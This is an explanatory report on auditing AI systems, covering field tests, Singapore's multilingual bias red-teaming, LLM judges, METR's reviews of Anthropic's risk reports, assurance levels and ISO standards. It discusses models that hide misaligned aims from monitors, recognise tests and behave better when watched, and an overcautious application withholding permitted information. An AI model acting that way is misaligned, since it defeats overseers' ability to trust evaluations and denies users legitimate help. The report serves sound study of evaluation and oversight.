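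Annotators gave the meal planner 9.00 for problems with basic functionality in model testing, but only 1.88 in field testing. Greenberg and colleagues suggest that users may have missed faults that annotators noticed, that the application may cope badly with isolated automated prompts, or that the prompts may not have resembled real use. The prompts do seem to explain part of the gap. One of the eight is a question about whether the ingredients should include cheese, which makes little sense except as a reply to an earlier recipe.

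Field testers and annotators also disagreed about the television guide. The testers gave it 0.0 for revealing spoilers, the best possible score, but 5.00 for being unhelpful, incomplete and unsatisfying. The annotators gave the field tests 3.26 for rule violations. An overcautious application could produce all these results, because withholding permitted information annoyed testers and also counted as a violation.

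Taking the highest score as the overall result prevents a good result on one test from hiding a bad one on another. But it also gives a lot of influence to any test that produces an extreme result, and Greenberg and colleagues warn that the meal planner's high scores came from small samples. If NIST had averaged the three tests, the meal planner would have scored 4.16 instead of 6.30. NIST does not yet calculate the uncertainty of these scores and warns against using them to rank the applications, which also had different tasks.

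### Singapore's test for cultural bias

American testers would probably not recognise many of the stereotypes that matter in Thailand or India. In late 2024, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) and Humane Intelligence recruited 54 experts in fields such as linguistics, sociology and cultural studies to look for such stereotypes in four language models. The experts came from China, India, Indonesia, Japan, Malaysia, Singapore, South Korea, Thailand and Vietnam. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025) describes the exercise and an online version with 308 participants from seven countries.

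The experts first discussed which biases mattered most in their countries. They started from the categories in an American bias benchmark but added others, such as caste in India. Vietnamese participants brought up prejudice against younger people, since their society gives older people more respect. In the exercise, participants questioned the models in English and in a regional language. The organisers hid the models' names and told participants to behave like ordinary users rather than hackers.

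Participants flagged any answer they considered biased and explained why. An annotator then decided whether it was harmful:

| Kind of bias | Flagged answers upheld, English | Flagged answers upheld, regional languages |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 103 of 218 (47%) | 245 of 352 (70%) |
| Geography or national identity | 88 of 180 (49%) | 214 of 330 (65%) |
| Race, religion or ethnicity | 115 of 207 (56%) | 190 of 298 (64%) |
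| Wealth and social class | 67 of 145 (46%) | 186 of 281 (66%) |
| Specific to one country | 35 of 79 (44%) | 92 of 119 (77%) |
| All | 408 of 829 (49%) | 927 of 1,380 (67%) |

The online exercise produced another 3,104 flagged answers, of which annotators upheld 1,887 (61%).

These percentages are shares of only the answers that participants had already flagged, although IMDA calls them success rates and in one place describes the 56% as a share of all prompts. If someone asked 20 questions, flagged two answers and the annotator upheld one, the table would show 50%, although the model gave a biased answer to only one question in 20.

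IMDA also reports that gender bias made up 26.1% of upheld answers, the largest share of any category. It made up 25.8% of flagged answers, and the other categories' shares were also similar in both groups. The ranking therefore mostly reflects what participants submitted and doesn't show which biases are most common in the models.

Testing only in English would have missed the 927 biased answers in other languages, about 69% of the total from the in-person exercise. One participant asked in Malay whether women or men fall for online scams more easily. The model answered that women aged 20 to 40 are easy victims because they like replying to emails that offer jobs and money. A Thai participant gave a false and insulting explanation of an idiom about older women, and the model repeated it. The idiom actually describes someone clever or experienced.

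Other biases appeared in English, but recognising them required local knowledge. A participant asked for a dialogue between three Singaporean prisoners, convicted of gambling, drunkenness and drug use. The model named them Kok Wei, Siva and Razif, matching each offence to a stereotype about Chinese, Indian or Malay people. A reviewer unfamiliar with Singapore might have seen the names as a sign of diversity.

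IMDA interprets the higher percentage in regional languages as a sign that the models' safeguards are weaker in those languages. This is plausible, but stricter regional annotators could have produced the same gap, since IMDA-affiliated staff graded the English answers and a separate annotator for each country graded the regional-language answers. Bilingual annotators could help separate these explanations by grading answers to the same questions in both languages.

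The exercise also doesn't establish how common bias is in everyday use. Participants earned points for finding it, with more points for using fewer prompts, which helps explain why 86.1% of the upheld cases needed only one. Some questions forced the model to choose, for example by asking which of three Koreans from different regions was the prettiest. IMDA acknowledges that a model may simply pick the first option, and suggests reversing the order to check. The results still show that people can get biased answers without technical tricks.

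IMDA has since moved from testing models to testing applications. Its *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) describes an exercise in which more than 80 people from 14 Asian countries tested whether applications leak data.

### Can red-teaming be systematic?

Critics often complain that red-teaming has no agreed method. IMDA (2025) makes the same criticism and offers its own procedure as a starting point. The organisers define the risk with local experts, design the exercise, train people to grade the answers and analyse the results. Following these steps makes an exercise easier to repeat in another country, but the problems with IMDA's percentages show that the results may still not be comparable.

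Kennedy and colleagues also report that companies' own red teams may lack diversity or know too much about the system, and that they tend to look for harms the developer has already defined. Another criticism is that standard lists of harms can be too general for a particular country or use. Kennedy and colleagues think large public exercises can address both problems. Several of them work for Humane Intelligence, which runs such exercises, but the Singapore results support their point about local knowledge. A large group of volunteers is still not a representative sample of users.

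*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) recommends combining red-teaming with a wider programme of testing. It calls for studies of longer interactions between people and AI, and of later effects such as changes in users' behaviour. ARIA's field tests partly do this, but a test in which someone plans one meal cannot show what happens after months of use.

Testers following a completely fixed procedure could miss faults that the organisers had not imagined. A reasonable compromise is to let testers explore freely first to find new problems. A second team could then follow written instructions to repeat each finding on several versions of the application, counting both failed and successful attempts. This would produce numbers that other people could check.

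### Singapore's assurance pilot

In February 2025, IMDA and its non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot, which paired 17 organisations that used generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. According to the foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*, each application had to be in use or intended for use. The testing firm could not have built or deployed the application, and it had to test the whole application rather than just the underlying model. The pilot included only technical tests and did not assess whether companies had followed the right procedures.

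Most of the applications had more than one function. According to AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Pilot*, 15 summarised text, 13 looked up documents before answering, 12 extracted data from unstructured material and 10 were conversational chatbots. Participants were most interested in accuracy and robustness, compliance with use-specific rules, and content safety.

The testers rarely used ready-made benchmarks, except to check that applications for the public didn't produce harmful content. Most built their own test data, and many added red-teaming or simulated conversations to cover unusual cases. In a hypothetical test of a tool that summarises hospital records, doctors could list the facts that each of 200 summaries must include, and testers could count omissions and made-up facts. In a hypothetical test of a bank's chatbot, testers could simulate customers who ask about products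 that don't exist, change their minds halfway through or try to obtain someone else's account details.

AI Verify Foundation (2025) advises companies not to expect their test data to be suitable. A new application has no history of real conversations, and existing records may contain private information or too few of the rare cases that matter most. Someone also has to decide what the right answers are, which in the hospital example would require doctors to read 200 records before testing could begin.

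Companies can generate artificial data instead, but it may leave out what makes real users difficult, as happened with the simulated patients in the British chatbot study. A company could reduce this risk by collecting a small sample of real conversations, with permission, and checking whether the artificial ones contain the same kinds of mistakes and missing information.

The pilot led to a permanent programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, which opened on 7 July 2025. According to OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026, updated in May), tests take up to three months and end in a published case study or report. The list of risks has grown. AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?* describes an early testing guide that covered false statements, undesirable content, data leaks and adversarial attacks. The Sandbox also considers effects on health and safety, lack of human oversight and breaches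 of regulations.

Despite its name, the Sandbox does not provide testing software or grant regulatory approval. It accepts only applications from which its organisers would learn something new. Other companies can therefore learn how to test from its case studies, but the case studies cannot show how reliable AI applications are in general. Taking part shows that a company was willing to let outsiders test its product, but does not show that the product passed.

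### Language models as judges

Testing an application can produce thousands of answers, too many for experts to read. Many testers therefore use a language model as a judge, giving it the question, the answer and a set of grading rules. In the Singapore pilot, AI judges and human review were the most common methods. The AI Verify Foundation reports that participants liked the scale and flexibility of AI judges but said the judges needed controls. ARIA's published scores were based only on human judgements.

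A judge that is right most of the time can still badly distort a low failure rate. Let p be the true failure rate, a the share of real failures that the judge catches, and b the share of acceptable answers that it wrongly marks as failures. The judge will report a failure rate of:

r = ap + b(1 − p)

Suppose an application fails in 1% of answers, and the judge catches 90% of the failures but wrongly flags 5% of the acceptable answers. In 1,000 answers, the judge will flag 9 of the 10 failures and about 50 of the 990 acceptable answers. The reported failure rate will be almost 6%, and about five out of six flags will be wrong.

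The testers can correct the total if they know the judge's error rates:

p = (r − b)/(a − b)

To estimate a and b, human experts have to grade a random sample of the same answers without seeing the judge's verdicts. The sample must include answers the judge accepted, because checking only the flagged ones would not show which failures it missed. When failures are rare, testers may also need to add known failures to estimate a with any precision.

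The errors can also differ between groups. If the same judge wrongly flags 5% of good answers in English but 12% in Thai, an application with a 1% failure rate in both languages will appear to fail about 6% of the time in English and 13% in Thai. The judge may also make the opposite error and accept an insulting explanation of a Thai idiom it can't interpret. Human annotation is expensive, so IMDA wants to automate more of its testing. It would then need to check any AI judge separately in each language.

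Human graders also disagree, and IMDA found that annotation was the hardest part of its challenge. Some annotators wanted a sliding scale instead of a choice between "harmful" and "not harmful". Using an AI judge would speed up annotation but would not settle what should count as harmful. EDB, Singapore's economic development agency, reports that the assurance pilot needed human experts at every stage, from designing the tests to interpreting the results.

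### Following a model into the system around it

Even a thorough test of an application may miss faults that arise where it connects to other systems. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) compares this problem with the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft in 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. Boeing had updated the control software without adequate review, and the pilots lacked training to counter its errors. Aviation auditors are supposed to test such connections directly, because testing each part alone cannot show how the parts work together.

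Davis and colleagues screened 4,259 documents on AI auditing and found 58 that dealt seriously with these connections. They distinguish three places where an auditor can look:

| Connection | Example of what an auditor would check |
|---|---|
| Between parts of one AI system | Whether errors in transferring a patient's record change the diagnosis |
| Between an AI system and its surroundings | How doctors use its recommendations when deciding whom to treat first |
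| Between several AI systems | Whether one model's summary misleads another that predicts a patient's risk |

Good scores for each part can give false confidence in the whole application. If four parts each work correctly 98% of the time and their errors are independent, the whole sequence works correctly about 92% of the time. A mismatch between parts can make the result much worse. For example, a summary may be accurate but leave out the one measurement the next model needs.

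Few of the 58 documents measured qualities specific to these connections. Six considered whether the connected parts were compatible, five whether anything necessary was missing, and four whether someone had clear authority over the system's decisions. Some called themselves system audits but measured only the model's accuracy. About two-thirds of the 58 proposed a method instead of applying an existing one, so there is little evidence yet about which methods find real faults. The search ended in November 2024, before NIST published its ARIA results or Singapore started its assurance pilot.

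Limited access hinders even a willing auditor. A hospital can study how its doctors use a tool, but it may not know when the supplier of the underlying model changes it. Suppliers can also withdraw a model. Davis and colleagues describe how Belo, an Argentine financial company, lost access to Anthropic's Claude without warning, which disrupted more than 60 accounts. To find that risk beforehand, an auditor would have had to read the supply contract and try running the service with the model switched off, because testing the model's answers would not have revealed it.

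## Checking what frontier AI companies say about their own safety

Many documents, such as supply contracts, can reveal risks that no test of a model's answers would show. Frontier AI companies, which build the most capable general-purpose models, publish hundreds of pages about safety, but outsiders can rarely check their claims because most of the supporting evidence is confidential.

In a documentation review, the auditor first lists the claims that matter to the decision. The auditor then works out what evidence would support each claim and looks for it in logs, test results and interviews with the people who did the work. Suppose a company writes that a filter screens every request for help with biological weapons. The auditor would need a list of all the ways people can reach the model, and logs showing that the filter ran on each. If the logs show that the filter didn't run on one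 of them, the auditor records a contradiction. If the company kept no logs for that route, the auditor records a gap, because the claim might still be true.

A vague claim, such as a company's statement that it takes safety seriously, is harder to deal with than a false one because nobody can verify or refute it. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that AI companies rarely make structured, standardised claims that an outsider could check. Cotra adds that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control, and worries that people talk about "auditing" such risks before the science can support it.

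### Model cards, system cards and risk reports

Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed the model card in 2019, a short document in which a developer states what a model is for and how well it works. They wanted developers to report accuracy separately for groups and combinations of groups, as *Gender Shades* had done for face analysis. A system card is usually longer and also covers the filters and other software around the model. In a risk report, a company presents its argument for how much danger its models pose at a given date, and it can include unreleased models.

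Developers vary greatly in how much they disclose. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, an academic scorecard, gave companies an average of 40 points out of 100 in 2025, down from 58 a year earlier, although its researchers had also changed the criteria. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel et al., 2025) examined 186 reports that developers had released with their models and 183 later evaluations. The developers' reporting on social impact was sparse and often superficial, and it had declined over time for bias and environmental impact. Outside researchers covered bias more broadly and rigorously.

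Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes some of the most detailed risk reports. The August 2026 edition is 186 pages long, and the commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, found much new information in it, some of it alarming. The report's chapter on misalignment, meaning a model's pursuit of aims its developers did not intend, rests on eight numbered claims. Among them, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) states that severe, pervasive misalignment unknown to the company is "very unlikely", and that if it did exist, the company's safeguards would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

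Numbering the claims helps an auditor check each one and then how they fit together. Suppose the chance of such misalignment were 5%, and the chance that the safeguards would fail were 40%. If the two were independent, the combined risk would be 2%. But a model that could hide its aims from testers might also hide its actions from the company's monitors. If that raised the safeguards' chance of failing against such a model to 80%, the combined risk would be 4%, even though both original figures looked reasonable on their own.

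### METR's review of the February report

METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, has reviewed Anthropic's reports since 2025. The first review covered a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 (METR, 2025). METR acknowledged at the time that its methods would not work against a developer determined to game the review. In March 2026, it reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6, with access to an unredacted version (METR, 2026).

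METR's May review (2026) shows most clearly how the method works. In its February risk report, Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 and weaker Anthropic models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR agreed with this conclusion but found that the evidence in the report did not establish it.

Part of the evidence was a survey of Anthropic's staff about their use of the model. METR criticised its small sample, framing and coarse answer options, and pointed out that people find it hard to judge such things accurately. In a 2025 METR experiment, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, when it had made them 19% slower. METR also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

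A single missing answer would make little difference to the statistics. If all 15 respondents to a hypothetical survey said no, up to 18% of all staff could still disagree, using the usual 95% confidence limit. With 14 respondents, the limit would be 19%. The mistake is more useful as a sign of how carefully the company checked its evidence, and an auditor can find it only by comparing the summary with the individual responses.

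METR had a more serious objection to the argument itself. It said Anthropic had focused on the full automation of research and overlooked that AI could greatly speed up research before replacing researchers.

METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic if it had relied only on the evidence in the report. It accepted the conclusion because later evidence, including its own tests, indicated that Opus 4.6 could not do research and development in key fields. A headline saying that METR "agreed" with Anthropic would be true but would omit the main finding. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that Anthropic relied substantially on non-public evidence, such as internal test suites, so an ordinary reader could not have done the same check.

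### The August report

METR reviewed two parts of the August risk report, with very different levels of access. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could redact their review or veto its publication, but it removed nothing. The lack of redactions is only mildly reassuring, because the reviewers had seen no underlying data and so had little confidential information to reveal.

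METR also had extensive internal data for the section on automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risks from the models covered, those of 15 July, were low. But METR considers it plausible that these models had already crossed the early warning threshold in Anthropic's safety policy.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the report, which described the evidence differently. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of the company's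 leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The public statement matched Anthropic's central estimate, so it wasn't outright false, but a reader wouldn't have guessed how close the estimate was to 2 or that the company thought the true figure might be higher. The auditor's most useful comparison here was between two versions of the same document.

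*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Cotra, who works at METR, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed its "dramatic acceleration" threshold. Anthropic said in an amended securities filing on 10 November that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

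### How METR estimated the speed of progress

On 5 November, METR published both its review of the August report and a separate assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks on the work, from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and studied data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use inside the company. Brinsa reports that METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models, and that Anthropic could decline individual requests for information.

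The main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale. The Epoch index treats a model's expected score on a benchmark as depending on the model's capability, C, the benchmark's difficulty, D, and a number, a, for how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones:

Expected score = 1/(1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Fitting this equation to many scores at once puts models on one scale even if they took different tests. The equation also shows why easy benchmarks become uninformative. With a = 1, a model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty and 73% when its capability is one point higher. But a model four points above the difficulty scores 98.2% and one five points above scores 99.3%, so a few badly written questions could hide the difference between them. METR notes that Anthropic's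 benchmarks are increasingly saturated in this way.

METR compared how quickly the index had risen since October 2025 with its earlier rate. If it had previously risen by 10 points a year and then rose by 19, the ratio would be 1.9. Different choices gave different results:

| Analysis | Recent rate of progress compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of AECI scores | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
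| Alternative choices in the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The lower figure for all developers has at least two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been understated, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. METR did not determine which is right.

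METR guesses that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If progress doubled in speed, this means it would have reached only about 1.2 times the old rate without AI. The 80% figure is much less certain than the doubling because it depends on judgements about what the company would have achieved without AI. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It also reports that AI could not yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life".

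All these figures concern well-specified tasks, and METR is unsure how closely they track real-world usefulness. They measure something narrower than "AI progress". The exam questions were similarly narrow, and failed to predict how patients would fare with a chatbot.

### What Anthropic redacted

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to the assessment, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. The company described its redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Bot Mutiny reports that the redactions covered estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

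The explanation is plausible, since a rival would want to know which research methods work and what slows Anthropic down. But readers need the same information to judge whether progress will keep accelerating. METR also writes that much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be read in several ways, so another team might have reached a different conclusion.

METR had kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. It also listed the kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know how much they are taking on trust, which undisclosed redactions would have hidden.

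Redactions are not always this extensive. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risk from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where METR noted it. Companies may find it easier to disclose how they supervise their agents than how quickly their research is advancing.

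Anthropic also dropped part of the November assessment midway through. METR had planned to check how the company divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer, but it reached no conclusion about this.

### Four levels of assurance

A reader who sees only the words "independent assessment" cannot tell a three-week test from years of inspection. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make the difference explicit:

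| Level | Typical duration | What the auditors can examine | What they still take on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Answers from several versions of a model, with filters on and off; selected documents; key staff | Most of what the company tells them |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some of the model's inner workings; samples of training and test logs; records of computing use and decisions; staff from several departments | That their samples are representative and nobody is actively deceiving them |
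| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models in full; any system, process or decision; internal communications about safety | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware and premises, with unannounced inspections by several independent teams | That nobody has found a completely new way to evade the checks |

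After three weeks, an AAL-1 auditor could report finding no sign that a model can reliably help with new cyberattacks. An AAL-2 auditor could say that the company's own tests gave the same results when repeated, and that the company followed its release procedure. These checks would expose carelessness and selective reporting, but probably not a well-organised fraud. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies.

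They consider AAL-3 and AAL-4 technically and organisationally infeasible for now. Both levels depend on compute accounting, in which auditors match a company's chip use to known work so that the company cannot train a model in secret. This is difficult to do precisely enough. A company with 100,000 chips has 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If auditors could account for 95% of them, the remaining 3.6 million would exceed the 2.8 million that the Chinese company DeepSeek reported using to train its V3 model in 2024. AAL-4 would also require hardware that can prove what it has been running, with checks robust enough to catch a wealthy company trying to cheat.

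In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if significant investment began soon. They called both dates uncertain.

METR's November assessment doesn't fit neatly into one level. It lasted nearly three months and drew on internal records and staff interviews, as an AAL-2 audit would. But METR did not test the unreleased models, and Anthropic withdrew the check of computing use. The assessment covered one question in unusual depth and gave no formal assurance opinion on the company as a whole.

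### Auditing the company as well as the model

An audit of Anthropic's public product may not be enough, because the company can use unreleased models in its research long before the public knows they exist. According to Mowshowitz, adding recent internal models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Brundage and colleagues call it portfolio blindness when an auditor examines the most visible system and misses a riskier one elsewhere in the company.

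Safeguards can also differ between ways of accessing the same technology. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the August risk report disclosed an 11-month gap in the use of these filters. Anthropic also downgraded its February verdict. No test of the public chatbot would have found the gap.

Information security is another reason to examine the whole company. A company may protect its public service very well but not the computers that store the model's weights. Someone who stole the weights could run the model without any of the company's filters. Brundage and colleagues note that thieves have taken research secrets from at least two frontier AI companies.

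They therefore want auditors to look at models and the software around them, computing hardware, and governance together. Governance includes who can approve a release, what happens after an incident, and whether staff cut corners in practice. Such an audit would cover decisions like how OpenAI handled its testers' doubts in April 2025.

The proposal's contributors include people who would carry out the audits, such as staff of METR and Apollo Research, which both evaluate frontier models. Their experience is valuable, but their organisations would also benefit from greater demand for audits.

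### Secrecy, staff and money

Giving auditors more access creates more places where secrets can leak. In March 2026, attackers stole a key that gave METR access to public AI models, and in May others probed its systems and tried but failed to reach internal data. METR (2026) believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security.

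Companies can reduce this risk without refusing access. Auditors can work on the company's premises with monitored equipment, or a small team can see the most sensitive records and report only its conclusions to colleagues. Companies preparing for mergers already use similar "clean teams". Brundage and colleagues also want to keep companies from watching the auditors' tests, since a company that knows the questions could train its models to answer them. A technical system that protects both sides' secrets has worked in a trial with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, but only on small systems not in real use.

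On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team of auditors from METR had begun to receive "employee-like access". Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees have company equipment and workspace, and that Anthropic can still require redactions of certain sensitive findings.

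Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR lacks the independence, staff and authority for this role. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. During the November assessment, one team member discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. METR disclosed this, and a colleague who had no such conflict reviewed that person's work.

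METR's record is some evidence against the objection that it cannot be independent. It published its criticism of the February report, including the miscounted answer, and also criticised the August report. The objection that it lacks authority is stronger, because Anthropic can refuse requests, end a line of inquiry and remove evidence, and METR's only real remedy is to tell the public. METR acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

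Staffing is a problem even for a willing company. The November assessment took about 27 person-weeks to examine one question at one company. At that rate, covering four questions at each of five companies once a year would take about 550 person-weeks, or 12 people working full-time for 46 weeks. Twelve is a manageable number, but these people would need scarce expertise, and the companies release models more than once a year.

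Brundage and colleagues estimate, with great uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. The higher levels could cost several million dollars a year. A company that spends billions on computing could easily pay this, but it would be a heavy burden for a small developer.

An auditor paid by the company it audits has a reason to avoid offending that company. METR took no payment from Anthropic for the November assessment, only free use of its models, mostly for data analysis. That removes one conflict of interest, but METR still depends on Anthropic's goodwill for information. Brundage and colleagues would require someone other than the audited company to pay AAL-3 auditors. They also propose standard contract terms to stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods before people move between auditing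 and industry jobs.

### When a model recognises a test

Newer models more often recognise when someone is testing them. If a model behaves better in tests than in ordinary use, a good test result is weaker evidence of safety. One limitation Anthropic lists in the August risk report is that this awareness may be more common than the company believes.

A hypothetical calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous. A safe model passes the test 95% of the time, and a dangerous one that doesn't recognise the test passes 20% of the time. A dangerous model that does recognise it always passes:

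| How often a dangerous model recognises the test | Chance that it passes | Chance that a model is dangerous after passing |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 20% | 2.3% |
| Half the time | 60% | 6.6% |
| Nine times in ten | 92% | 9.7% |

In the last case, the auditor learns almost nothing from the pass. Repeating the test may not help, because a model that recognises it once will probably recognise it again. A failure is still informative, since recognising a test is unlikely to make a model behave worse than usual. Recognising a test does not prove that a model is deceptive, because it might have behaved just as well if it had not recognised the test.

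This is another reason for auditors to examine records of what models did in real work and who noticed when something went wrong, as well as test scores. These records also have limits, because a monitor can miss bad behaviour and a company can choose which incidents to include.

### Where fairness fits in

Fairness plays little part in these audits. METR's reviews of Anthropic concern sabotage, misalignment and automated research, none of which requires comparing results between groups of people. Brundage and colleagues name four categories of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, poor information security, and social effects such as addiction to AI. Discrimination has no category of its own, though an auditor could include a subgroup test under unintended behaviour. Brundage and colleagues also judge that two state laws on frontier AI, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act,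 leave out social effects entirely.

System cards sometimes include a bias benchmark. OpenAI's card for GPT-5, for example, gives scores on BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions that test whether a model fills in missing facts with stereotypes. A good score may not carry over to more realistic tasks, as the résumé experiments showed.

Frontier auditors have good reason to prioritize catastrophic risks, but safety measures can also treat people unequally. Suppose a bioweapon filter catches 99% of dangerous requests in both English and Hindi, but wrongly blocks 1% of harmless biology questions in English and 4% in Hindi. An auditor who counted only the dangerous requests would pass the filter and miss that students who write in Hindi are four times as likely to have a harmless question refused.

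## Who may audit AI, and to what professional standard

METR needed no licence to assess Anthropic, and neither does a firm that sells bias audits of hiring software in New York. Financial auditors have to pass exams, follow published auditing standards and answer to a regulator. AI auditors are only beginning to acquire equivalents, and people use the words "standard" and "certified" for several different things:

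| What the assessor examines | Example | What a good result means |
|---|---|---|
| An organisation's management system | ISO/IEC 42001 | The organisation has procedures for managing AI and follows them |
| A product | The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems | The AI system meets a list of requirements |
| The body that does the auditing | ISO/IEC 42006 | The auditing body has competent staff and sound procedures |
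| An individual auditor | ISACA's Advanced in AI Audit | The person has passed an exam |

A supplier that calls itself "certified" could mean any of these, but only a product assessment directly concerns the system the customer is buying.

### Certification and accreditation

Certification is a statement by an outside body that an organisation, product or person meets a standard. Accreditation is a statement by a higher authority that the outside body is competent to certify. A British software company that wants its management of AI certified pays a certification body to examine it. The United Kingdom Accreditation Service examines certification bodies. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes the standard but doesn't certify anyone.

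A certification body can work without accreditation, so a customer should check who issued the certificate and who, if anyone, accredited the issuer. The customer should also read the certificate's scope, because it may cover only one department or product line.

### What an assurance opinion says

Accountants have more precise terms for how sure they are. Their main standard for subjects other than financial accounts is ISAE 3000, from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board. BABL AI's *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance* argues that AI auditors should adopt the standard's structure, which separates five roles: being responsible for the subject, measuring it, commissioning the audit, carrying it out and relying on the result. In a New York bias audit, the employer is responsible for using the software and usually pays the auditor, but job applicants are among those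 who need to trust the result.

An auditor can give two levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, the auditor collects enough evidence to state a positive opinion. For limited assurance, the auditor does less work and reports only that nothing suggested a serious problem. An auditor who finds a problem, or can't get enough evidence, has to modify the opinion:

| Kind of conclusion | Typical wording |
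|---|---|
| Reasonable assurance | "In our opinion, the company complied, in all material respects, with the criteria." |
| Limited assurance | "Nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe the company did not comply." |
| Qualified | "Except for the matter described, the company complied." |
| Adverse | "The company did not comply." |
| Disclaimer | "We do not express a conclusion." |

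The two levels differ largely in how hard the auditor looked. Suppose a company has promised to answer complaints within three days but is late in 5% of cases. An auditor who checks 10 complaints has a 40% chance of finding a late answer, while one who checks 60 has a 95% chance. If neither found any, both could truthfully write that nothing had come to their attention, but the statement from the auditor who checked 10 would be much weaker evidence that the company keeps its promise.

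Even reasonable assurance covers only whether the criteria are met. If the criterion is that a company has a fairness policy, the auditor can be almost certain that the company has one and still not know whether its software is fair. The AI Assurance Levels for frontier companies instead address how much access and scrutiny an audit involves.

### The ISO standards

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is the main international standard for managing AI. An auditor checks whether the organisation has an AI policy, has put named people in charge, assesses risks and effects on people, and audits itself. The auditor also samples records and interviews staff to see whether they follow the procedures. An annex lists 38 controls on subjects such as data quality, suppliers and reporting concerns. The organisation may leave out a control if it can justify doing so. A certificate normally lasts three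 years, with a shorter check each year.

A 42001 certificate does not certify that a model is fair or safe, because the standard sets no maximum error rate and no minimum impact ratio. A company could find that its hiring software selects women at 60% of the rate for men, record the risk, assign someone to monitor it and keep its certificate. The certificate still has some value, because a company that keeps no records of its tests would probably not get one. Amsterdam could plausibly have earned one for its careful work on Smart Check, but the model would have been just as biased in the pilot.

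ISO/IEC 42005, published in 2025, gives guidance on impact assessments. It recommends that an organisation describe the system's intended uses and foreseeable misuses, its data and the people it may affect, and then consider benefits as well as harms. It sets no requirements, so an organisation cannot be certified against it, but an auditor can use it to check an impact assessment for omissions.

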